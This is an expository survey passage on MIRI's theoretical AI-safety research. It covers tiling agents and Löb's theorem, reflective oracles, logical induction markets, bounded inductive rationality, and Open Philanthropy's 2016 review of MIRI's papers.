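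Theorists also have to avoid giving an agent too much trust in its successors. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Soares described the procrastination paradox, in which an agent has to press a button at some point but doesn't mind when. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to an identical successor. If it could prove that its successors would make sure the button gets pressed, it could prove that waiting a day is fine. Every successor would reason the same way, so none would ever press the button.

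Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism allows an endless chain of agents that all use the same theory. The theory contains a constant κ, a whole number whose value no proof determines. One version adds the axiom that if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. Suppose the agent's goal is to avoid disaster for the next κ steps. The successor acts only when it has proved that its action is safe for κ steps, so the builder can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. This is enough because building the successor takes one of the builder's κ steps.

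A comment on *Tiling Agents with Transfinite Parametric Polymorphism* explains that the agents never discover anything about κ and can always build another like themselves. Some readers had thought that the chain must end when an agent far enough along discovers that κ is too small. The approach does have two limitations. The goal must be one that an agent can measure out in steps, such as staying safe, and each agent can prove only that it will stay safe up to a number it cannot name.

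Model polymorphism replaces the number κ with a mathematical universe in which the theory's theorems are true, and a successor's proofs then hold in a smaller universe than its builder's. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented the idea in HOL, a computer program for proving theorems. It requires assuming that an endless hierarchy of extremely large infinite sets exists, which the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove. An outside reviewer noted that their paper had no worked example of a self-updating program, and apparently no working checker for proofs written inside HOL. Soares agreed and reported that Kumar's follow-up project was going slowly because HOL needed further development.

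### Trust in degrees

Self-reference also causes trouble for an agent that works with probabilities. Alfred Tarski proved that no theory containing arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences, and a similar difficulty affects certainty. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that even a minimal set of axioms becomes contradictory if we add the principle that anyone who is certain of something is also certain of being certain. The proof uses a relative of the liar paradox, a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1".

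In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had already found a way to live with such sentences. They asked for an assignment of probabilities P, over a language that can talk about P, with the following property for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

They proved that one exists. The strict inequalities matter, as λ shows. Suppose P(λ) were 0.9. P would then be certain that P(λ) lies between 0.8 and 0.95, so it would be certain that λ is true, and P(λ) would be 1. The same argument rules out every value below 1, so P(λ) is 1. But P is also certain that P(λ) is just below 1, so it is wrong about itself, though by less than any positive margin.

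The system therefore avoids contradiction by allowing a tiny error in its self-knowledge. The proof also gives no practical method, and Demski and colleagues describe the system as not computationally feasible. Logical inductors, the subject of the next section, have a computable version of the same property. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), they come to know their own current probabilities with an error that shrinks towards zero.

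*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) took a similar approach to programs that reason about one another. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query. This one answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above p, even if that program flips coins and queries the same oracle. It must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p.

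A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above ½, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program outputs 0, and if it always answers "no", the program outputs 1, so both answers would be false. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. The proof shows that a single oracle can handle all such programs, though no algorithm can compute such an oracle.

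Reflective oracles led to a result on an older problem in game theory. A player who updates beliefs about opponents will come to predict them if those beliefs initially gave some probability, however small, to the opponents' actual strategies. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and it is surprisingly hard to meet. Suppose that two players each assign some probability to every strategy a computer could carry out, and each plays the best reply to that mixture. The best reply is generally not one a computer could carry out, so neither player has considered the strategy the other is using.

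An agent that models an equally capable successor is in the same position. In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs over the class itself. They also showed that agents in an unknown environment can come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching strategy alone. Each agent does this by drawing one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, acting on it for a while, and then drawing again.

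Nine years later, Leike and Taylor returned to the problem with Wyeth and Hutter. Their paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), describes a class of strategies with a grain of truth for any computable game. Every strategy in the class is limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, though there is no general way to tell when it has settled. The class includes strategies that approach an equilibrium even when the players don't know which game they are in. The paper also extends reflective oracles beyond yes-or-no outputs and tightens the earlier proofs. These results are about agents predicting their equals. They don't show that an agent would choose to build an equal, or that the equal would keep its goals.

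### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. Demski and colleagues attempt this in what they call mathematical sketches. By their definition, one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it does not prefer to. They hope the idea will eventually cover AI systems that rewrite themselves, humans who rely on AI systems, and AI systems that let humans correct them.

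Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation, so it pays the $10 in the coin game. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in a single step. This version tiles almost trivially if the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behavior. For any policy that includes rewriting oneself, there is another that behaves identically without the rewriting, and in a fair world the two earn the same. The theorem is not very informative, as its creators say, because an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust a later self.

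A second version chooses a response to one situation at a time, which is more realistic but can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks its other press will be red with probability q, pressing red has an expected value of 5q dollars and pressing green 10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above two thirds. Pressing green both times would earn more, so an agent stuck pressing red has a good reason to rewrite itself.

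To prove that the second version tiles, they assume that:

- the world is fair,
- the agent has no coordination problem of the red-and-green kind,
- the agent knows that its later choices will follow the same decision rule,
- the agent expects the best value from choices it has not yet worked out,
- each rewrite changes the response to only one situation and cannot trigger further rewrites.

The proof then compares the agent's option of rewriting itself with that of staying unchanged. Rewriting itself to do x tomorrow is worth no more than taking the best possible action tomorrow. The agent already expects its later self to take that action, so it gains nothing by the rewrite. Unlike the builder in Löb's setting, it can reach this conclusion without proving anything about the correctness of its own theory.

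The result depends most on the fourth assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The fifth is just as restrictive, because a real successor would differ from its builder in far more than one response. The result also shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer a rewrite, so the agent might still carry out one it considers exactly as good as leaving itself alone.

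*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later post, loosens the chess-move assumption by letting the agent misjudge the value of its future choices by up to ε. This error doesn't grow in the proof, so the agent can overestimate the value of a rewrite by at most ε. The post acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee tiling.

### Do obstacles to proof matter for other reasoners?

Nobody at MIRI expected to build an AI out of a theorem prover, so the relevance of Löb's theorem depends on whether the same difficulty appears in other kinds of reasoner. Open Philanthropy had several of MIRI's papers reviewed in 2016, and one of its own reviewers took MIRI to be claiming that natural approaches to robust reasoning will resemble logic closely enough that obstacles to proof will also obstruct practical robust reasoners. The reviewer was sceptical and expected the problem to disappear for probabilistic reasoners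 that judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence humans use, but accepted that there was room for legitimate disagreement.

Soares replied that the description didn't quite capture MIRI's thinking, and that the systems he had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. He said logic was the best tool available for making claims such as "this program outputs 7". He agreed with most of the reviewer's scepticism, including the guess that principled probabilistic reasoning would not meet analogous problems. He thought they mainly disagreed about how hard it would be to align a very capable machine without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about whether basic research can change which kind of machine is built first.

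He gave a firmer answer to another reviewer, who expected real agents to rely on rules of thumb. He wrote that a heuristic that approximates something that wouldn't work probably won't work well either, and that self-defeating sentences are not peculiar to logic. The contradiction over certainty shows he was right about the sentences. But the 2013 result on probabilities suggests that an approximation can work where the exact version fails. An error smaller than any fraction is enough to remove the paradox, and a neural network's knowledge of itself is much less exact than that.

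Christiano made a fuller case against the research in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the wiki Arbital. He argued that the value of building a particular successor is one more thing to estimate, so an AI that shared our values and made estimates as well as we do would judge it about as well as we would. Humans have no axiom of self-trust either. They trust themselves, as they trust a wise colleague, because of past experience, and new evidence can overrule that trust. Christiano thought that people would solve the problem on the way to human-level AI or could safely leave it to such an AI.

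The two sides also imagined very different numbers of rewrites. One defender of MIRI's work asked a critic to picture a human mind running as software and making a billion changes to itself. He thought that it would end up with very different values, or break, or see the danger and make far fewer changes, and that only formally verified proofs could give it enough confidence to make them all. Christiano thought "tens" of changes was closer. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply output more than thirteenfold (1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8), and by then the original safety work is obsolete. Older versions can also watch newer ones at work. He thought bugs that quietly change a system's goal while leaving it working almost as intended were rare, and easier to avoid than bugs in general.

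Christiano's argument is persuasive about Löb's theorem, but it assumes an AI that already shares our values and has well-calibrated beliefs, and whether anyone can build one is the hard part of the problem. If a system's goals were slightly wrong, good judgement about successors would preserve them. A commenter on the post announcing the tiling paper called the work's value for building safe AI "neither obvious nor certain" and allowed that AI builders might solve the problem as a side effect of something else. The commenter defended the work mainly because a difficulty stated precisely enough to tell whether a proof works is rare and useful.

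### Systems that improve themselves now

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine is the design closest to the agent in MIRI's theorems. It rewrites its own code only when it has proved that the rewrite will help. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built a descendant, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model edits the code of the program that runs it. They dropped the proofs, because proving that a change is beneficial is usually impossible in practice, and tested each new version on programming tasks instead. Its score on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. Löb's theorem is no obstacle to this system because it never tries to prove that its successor is sound. But the tests measure only how well a successor writes code, and a successor with worse goals could pass them.

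Theorists have begun to apply the old results to current models. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* represents a growing generative model by a formal theory of the statements it can prove, and concludes that the model can never fully verify itself. That follows if the theory describes the model fairly. But a network that produces text by statistical prediction can make mistakes and contradict itself, so it isn't obvious which theory, if any, describes it. On the constructive side, Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice.

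Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues without formal logic that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable system, including one made from itself, and so would probably avoid self-improvement. Most of his arguments are familiar ones about the danger AI poses to humans, applied to an AI facing a more capable AI. He grants that some AIs might lack the abilities needed to recognise the risk, while others might solve the alignment problem and then improve themselves safely. A tiling theorem that applied to trained networks could help an AI or its developers tell whether it had solved that problem, but the existing theorems cover only idealised agents.

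## Logical induction: assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements

A mathematician can think a conjecture likely without having a proof, and an AI system that cannot run a program to the end may still have to guess what the program will do. The proof-based agent of the last section cannot make such guesses because it acts only on what it has proved. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and three other MIRI researchers defined a standard for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, proved that a computer program can meet it, and derived many good reasoning habits from it.

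### The gap in probability theory

Suppose we know exactly what program a computer runs, but not what it will print. If the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, looking at the coin would settle the question. This is empirical uncertainty, which probability theory handles very well. If the program instead prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and we have not worked out that digit, no observation would help, because we lack only computation. Garrabrant and colleagues call this logical uncertainty.

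Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about unproved mathematical statements. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose B is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and that this claim is true. In formal logic, every statement implies a true one, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies B. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem as early as 1950. Others later proposed that a reasoner need obey the rule only after proving the implication, but that doesn't settle what probability to give the digit before then.

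The best-known argument for the laws of probability is about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti imagined a person who has to buy and sell bets at prices that match their probabilities. Someone who gives heads and tails a probability of one third each will sell a ticket that pays $1 on heads for about 33 cents, and a matching ticket on tails for the same price. Whoever buys both pays about 67 cents and is certain to receive $1. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and a person can rule out every Dutch book only by obeying the laws of probability.

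This test is much too strict for logical facts. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. A bookmaker with a computer that calculates π could win money from anyone who prices the digit at 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the betting test but limited how much computing the bookmaker can do.

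### A market in sentences

In the theory of logical induction, a reasoner posts a price every day for the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at the posted prices. A *deductive process* produces a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

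A *trader* is a program that produces a rule each day for how many shares to buy or sell, given all prices up to and including that day's. The program has to be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n stays below some polynomial in n, such as 5n³. One simple trader compares the price of φ with the price of the equivalent sentence "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, whatever φ is about. Traders only have to detect errors in the prices, which is the main difference from Solomonoff induction and similar methods, where each expert in the pool has to make its own predictions.

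Deciding whether a trader has beaten the market is tricky, because it may hold shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet. Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every *plausible world*. A plausible world on day n labels each sentence true or false in a way that agrees with the theorems published so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if both of these hold:

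- there is a fixed amount below which its net worth never falls, on any day and in any plausible world;
- there is no fixed amount above which its net worth never rises.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 20, the trader has risked less than $10 by then. Afterwards every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end.

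A trader can also profit from sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total, and once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", they are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a *logical inductor*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the shorter version of the paper, describes the forbidden strategy as one with finite risk tolerance and unbounded profits. The criterion still allows traders to make some money, which is unavoidable because nobody can set perfect prices from the start.

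The theory also depends on each trader's orders varying continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. Consider the sentence χ, "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents, χ is true and a share is worth $1, while at 50 cents or more a share is worthless. A trader that bought a share below 50 cents and sold one otherwise would profit at every price. If a continuous trader buys at some prices and sells at others, there is a price in between at which it does neither, and the market can settle there.

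### Why such a market exists

The main theorem is that for every deductive process, some program computes prices that satisfy the criterion. The proof constructs the program from three parts.

A *market maker* sets the day's prices against a single trader whose rule for the day it can read. It relies on the following adjustment, which it applies to every sentence the trader deals in:

new price = old price + number of shares the trader would buy at the old prices

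Sales count as negative purchases, and the adjusted prices have to stay between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a solid cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. So the adjustment leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

To see why those prices are safe, take a trader that buys 0.6 − p shares when the price is p. The adjustment moves every price to 0.6, where the trader buys nothing. If a trader instead buys one share at any price, the adjustment pushes the price up to $1, where the purchase cannot make a profit. In general, at the fixed point a trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it gains nothing in any world. A program may not be able to compute these prices exactly, so the market maker searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars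 on day n, which adds up to less than $1 over any number of days.

A *budgeter* limits a trader's losses. Given a budget of b dollars, it scales down any orders that could take the trader's losses past b in some plausible world. It doesn't change the orders of a trader that never comes close to this limit.

The *trading firm* combines all efficient traders into one. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time, so the proof lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and cuts the program off when it exceeds the number of steps that the polynomial allows. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. The firm gives trader number k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b), and traders join one at a time, so that there are only finitely many to simulate on any day. Since a trader with budget b loses at most b dollars, the firm as a whole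 loses at most

the sum, over all k and b, of 2^(−k−b) × b = 1 × 2 = $2

Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. A version of it with a large enough budget would do so too. The firm would collect a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains while losing at most $2 on the other traders, so it would also exploit the market. But the market maker sets each day's prices against the firm, so the firm can never gain more than $1 in total. Therefore no efficient trader exploits the market.

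Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock had already used prediction markets to build a learning algorithm. They claim to extend that work by letting the market cover every sentence in a formal language, including sentences about the market's own prices. A commenter thought they should also have mentioned the precedent of defensive forecasting, in which a forecaster chooses probabilities that a known betting strategy cannot profit from.

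### An example: distant digits of π

The claims "digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are short, but the deductive process takes an extremely long time to settle them. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is already far too long to write out. A sensible person with no shortcut for computing the digits would give each claim a probability of 10%, and a logical inductor's prices also end up at 10%.

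The theorem requires the claims to be pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an infinite sequence of them in which the long-run share of true claims differs from one tenth. Under this condition, the price of the nth claim on day n tends to 0.1.

To see why, suppose the price were below 7 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy on those days, never holding more than one unsettled share at a time. Its choice of days is an efficient rule, so in the long run a tenth of its shares must pay out. A thousand shares cost at most $70 and pay about $100, and the profit keeps growing while the possible loss stays bounded. The criterion forbids such exploitation. If the price were above 13 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could sell instead, taking in at least $130 for every $100 or so it paid out. The same argument works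 for any gap, however small, so the price has to approach 10 cents.

The price of a single claim moves to $0 or $1 as its digit becomes known. The limit of 10 cents applies to the price of the nth claim on day n, when its answer is still out of reach. The assumption of randomness is also unproved. Mathematicians have not even shown that 7s make up a tenth of the digits of π, though nearly all of them believe it.

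### What else follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty, some of them long-standing requests. They designed their algorithm to satisfy two of them, that a program can compute the probabilities and that nobody can run a Dutch book against them in practice. Ten more then followed. The most important consequences are these:

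- Convergence: the price of each sentence approaches a limit.
- Coherence in the limit: the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Every theorem gets 1, every refutable sentence gets 0, and if φ implies ψ then ψ's limit is at least as high as φ's.
- Timely learning: if an efficient program can write out a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long its proof is.
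- Logical relationships: if exactly one sentence in each of a series of groups is true, the prices within the nth group on day n come to add up to 1, even if nobody can tell which sentence it is.
- Calibration: among sentences priced at about 80 cents, about 80% are true in the long run, provided that the proportion settles down.
- Open-mindedness: if the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1.
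- Self-trust: roughly, the market's present price for a sentence, on the supposition that its later price will be above p, is at least p.

Convergence has the simplest proof. If the price of a sentence kept dropping below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could profit by buying at each low and selling at each high. The trader doesn't need to predict the swings, because the criterion applies to every efficient trader, including one whose program contains those two thresholds and waits for the price to cross them.

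Timely learning gives the theory its name. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. Running the program would prove each separate claim, "on input n it prints 0, 1 or 2". By day n the market's price for the nth claim is close to 1, possibly millions of years before the run would finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's later unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

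The calibration theorem needs its proviso because many claims can depend on a single unknown fact. Suppose one distant digit of π decides the truth of one claim, another digit decides the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. The right price for every claim is 50 cents. But if the tenth digit makes its billion claims true, nearly all the claims priced so far will be true. In cases like this the theorem guarantees only that the observed frequency returns close to the price again and again. In between, it can be far from the price.

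Self-trust is the property closest to the problem of the last section, where Löb's theorem stopped a proof-based agent from trusting its own proofs in general. Written loosely, it is

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Conditional on its later price for φ being above 95 cents, the market now prices φ at about 95 cents or more, even if φ currently looks unlikely. Sentences that refer to their own price need separate treatment. Let φ be "the later price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". If the later price is exactly 50 cents, φ is false, so conditional on that price, φ should be priced near 0. The theorem blurs the threshold slightly, and conditional on the later price being very close to 50 cents, the market prices φ at roughly 50 cents.

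The market's prices behave similarly for the consistency of arithmetic. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the limiting price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is below 1. But for every computable function f, however fast it grows, the price of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as n grows. This is more self-trust than the proof-based agent could achieve, but it concerns the accuracy of later beliefs. A logical inductor has no goals and takes no actions, so the theorem does not show whether an agent that used one would keep its goals when it built a successor.

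The algorithm lacks three of the remaining properties, and it is unclear whether it has the other two. One is Haim Gaifman's requirement that a reasoner become certain of a true general law as it sees more and more of its instances. No computable method can meet this requirement and also be coherent in the limit. The algorithm is also inefficient and does not choose well which questions are worth thinking about.

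### Guarantees with no date

All the consequences above hold in the limit or for large enough n, and the criterion sets no date by which any of them must begin to hold. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices arbitrarily on finitely many days, even the first billion. An engineer who knows only that a system is a logical inductor therefore knows nothing about its beliefs on any particular day.

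A guarantee on the speed of learning would help, but no computable guarantee can cover all sentences. Suppose a program could name, for each sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price must be above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is provable by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and one for a margin ε and a day after its deadline on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, open-mindedness keeps the limiting price below 1, so the price eventually misses a deadline and the second search succeeds. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability in arithmetic. This argument doesn't rule out useful rates for narrower classes of sentences.

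The running time is just as bad. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "abysmal" but don't give a figure, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The market maker in their proof tests candidate lists of prices by brute force, checking each list against every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. Just 100 sentences have about 10³⁰ labellings. A cleverer search could avoid some of this work, but the paper was not meant to supply a practical program.

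### What people claimed for it

The introduction to *Logical Induction* describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and logical inductors are not intended for practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the algorithm to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run but whose basic recipe is common in statistics and machine learning. They hoped that their recipe for combining traders would be similarly useful, and they expected that economists and game theorists could immediately replace their all-knowing idealised reasoners with logical inductors.

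On safety, they hoped that relating practical shortcuts to an ideal algorithm with known good behaviour would make it easier for scientists to build reliable systems. Their example was the variational autoencoder, a method for training neural networks that researchers can relate to exact Bayesian inference. They described logical induction as a first step towards models of rational agents that have limited computing power and must reason about themselves.

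Andrew Critch, one of the paper's five authors, made a bolder claim that year in the title of his talk at the EA Global conference in San Francisco, "Logical induction — progress in AI alignment". The organisers described the work as part of MIRI's effort to reason about highly advanced AI before it exists, and said the talk would cover some implications for what a very powerful AI system can learn.

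Before 2016 it was reasonable to suspect that self-reference would prevent any computable reasoner from having sensible beliefs about all of arithmetic and about itself. The logical induction theorem proves that such a reasoner exists, so a safety proposal that needs one does not require the impossible. But the theorem only describes what some reasoner can learn eventually. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long survey of research directions, points out that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and no useful estimates of how much computation it will need for a given task. An overseer worried about a powerful system would want to know both. The survey suggests adding them to the theory and sets a demanding test of success, which is that the theory should make it unnecessary to run any machine-learning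 experiment whose outcome it already predicts.

### Disputes about the definition

Some of the criticism came from people who work on the theory. A logical inductor's prices converge to limits that obey all the laws of probability, but a market that posted those limits from the first day would not be a logical inductor, because a trader could make unbounded gains against the fixed prices. One commenter saw this as a troubling sign that the criterion had ruled out the perfect reasoner.

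A theorist who had worked on the question found the result puzzling but far from damning. In unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, a more relaxed version of the criterion does allow constant prices. The theorist recalled, with some caution about the technical conditions, that the two versions agree on any pricing rule that has to work for every deductive process. They differ only on rules fitted to one particular deductive process, which can do well by having the answers built in. On this view, Garrabrant and colleagues should have required universality in the definition. The problem therefore seems to lie more in the wording than in the idea, although the supporting proof had not been published when the theorist described it.

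Another difficulty is reasoning about logical impossibilities. Mathematicians can sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. But the probability a logical inductor assigns to the theorem being false tends to 0, and probabilities conditional on a probability-0 event are undefined, so sensible answers aren't guaranteed in the limit. One reader suggested using the conditional probabilities from finite days, when the probability that the theorem is false may still be above 0, but doubted that this would work.

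This matters more for agents than for mathematicians. If an agent runs a fixed program, that program logically determines which action it will take, so when the agent asks what would happen if it did something else, it is asking about a contradiction. A theory of belief that gives unreliable answers to such questions needs some addition before it can serve as a theory of choice.

### From beliefs to decisions

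In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) aim to provide a theory of choice that does not assume logical omniscience. They note that this usual assumption leads to contradictions when an agent's environment contains a description of the agent, as is normal in game theory, where every player tries to predict the others.

In their theory, hypotheses about what to do take the place of traders. Each hypothesis recommends an action and predicts a reward, such as "take the left-hand box and you will get at least $5". Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones whose predictions of high reward prove accurate. The agent doesn't have to work out the logical consequences of its options, because it judges hypotheses by their results.

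They also prove a folk theorem for agents of this kind, which is a game theory result on the range of outcomes that players can settle into. This is useful for studying how several advanced systems might behave towards each other. The theory is best suited to repeated decisions where a bad experiment does little harm. Some hypotheses will predict a high reward for an action that leads into a trap, a situation where a mistake cannot be undone, and an agent that tests every hypothesis will eventually take that action. Traps cause the same problem for regret bounds, and a 2025 result connecting those bounds with logical induction is discussed under Kosoy's programme below.

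One reader of the original paper asked whether neural networks could replace the traders, for example with every strategy that a network of a billion parameters can express. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for such changes. Their framework doesn't depend on polynomial time, and a smaller class of traders gives a less capable reasoner that runs faster. The reply to the reader was that polynomial-time traders already include all such networks, as well as strategies that no network of that size can express. So the replacement would lose some guarantees, and the market maker's search would still take a lot of computation.

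The theorems do not apply to a language model. A logical inductor revises its probabilities forever, using more computing time each day, and the theorems describe where those revisions lead. A trained model has fixed weights and answers with limited computation, so it produces no such endless series. The idea of a trader can still suggest a test. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to a mathematical claim and 60% to its negation. A trader could sell a share in each for a total of $1.20 and would have to pay out exactly $1. The 20-cent difference measures the model's inconsistency at a particular time, which the theorems cannot do.

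## How funders and MIRI itself judged the theorems

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI, and it graded MIRI's theorems to help it decide. Its staff had found the research unusually hard to assess, because MIRI worked outside universities and few people had the background to judge it. Open Philanthropy therefore asked for the results that MIRI considered most noteworthy from the previous 18 months. It preferred work by newer staff, since it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. MIRI sent five results:

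- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", Fallenstein and Kumar's work on a theorem prover that can reason about its own proofs.
- "Inductive Coherence", a method for giving unproved statements probabilities that respect the logical relationships between them.
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", a method for making predictions when the answers may arrive very late or never.
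- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Kosoy on estimating quantities that are too expensive to compute.
- Logical induction, which nobody had yet written up.

Four technical advisers to the funder, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, took part in the review, and two of them read each of the first four results. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers of the same papers. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential for the time being, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's AI risk programme, heard a presentation and wrote reviews of it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the whole agenda was supposed to make AI safer.

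### Two kinds of grade

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave the two groups different questions. He asked the outsiders whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computation. He told MIRI that he would not ask the outsiders about AI risk. He asked the advisers how far each result advanced MIRI's agenda, regardless of what they thought of the agenda, and then how much further results of that kind would help with AI risk.

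Before the reviews began, Beckstead also asked MIRI to predict them. Soares sent him probabilities, with "meh" as the middle grade.

| Result | Soares's forecast for outside reviewers (bad / meh / good) | How the reviews turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection for HOL | 25% / 65% / 10% | One outside reviewer, favourable |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | Two outside reviewers, neither much impressed |
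| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% / 57% / 8% | Two outside reviewers, both critical |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

His forecasts were fairly good, except that he had expected little enthusiasm for the HOL paper. Its reviewer called it "an important milestone toward formal analysis of systems with some level of self-understanding" and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. The review is in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which covers the three published papers.

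The paper on delays got the worst reviews. One reviewer thought an expert could reproduce its results in a couple of weeks, and another thought a competent graduate student could do so in a day or two. The first reviewer also found gaps in the main proof. Soares, who had expected no serious technical flaws, agreed that the proof was lax, and his co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications. Someone at MIRI later conceded that the result was easy once one looked for it and that the proof had taken less than a week. The advisers judged all the reviewed work together to be roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

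Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected in advance to using difficulty as a measure of progress. He thought a hard proof usually showed that researchers were still confused about the subject. He said the ideas that would go into a safe AI would probably fit into three paragraphs, and a reviewer would think that anyone could have had them. He thought most of the benefit came from stating a problem clearly enough for other people to see that it was open. He counted even a failed proposal for an AI's off switch as progress, because it taught people which simple solution not to rely on.

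Yudkowsky was right that difficulty is a poor measure of importance, but his standard is hard for a funder to apply. People who have not worked on a deep problem may be unable to tell a simple idea that solves it from one that solves nothing, though they can at least estimate difficulty.

The advisers' views of the work's relevance did not match the outsiders' views of its difficulty. One adviser thought the HOL paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. Both advisers doubted that Löb's theorem would ever cause problems in real systems, but the second considered the paper about as promising as other safety research, most of which was speculative anyway.

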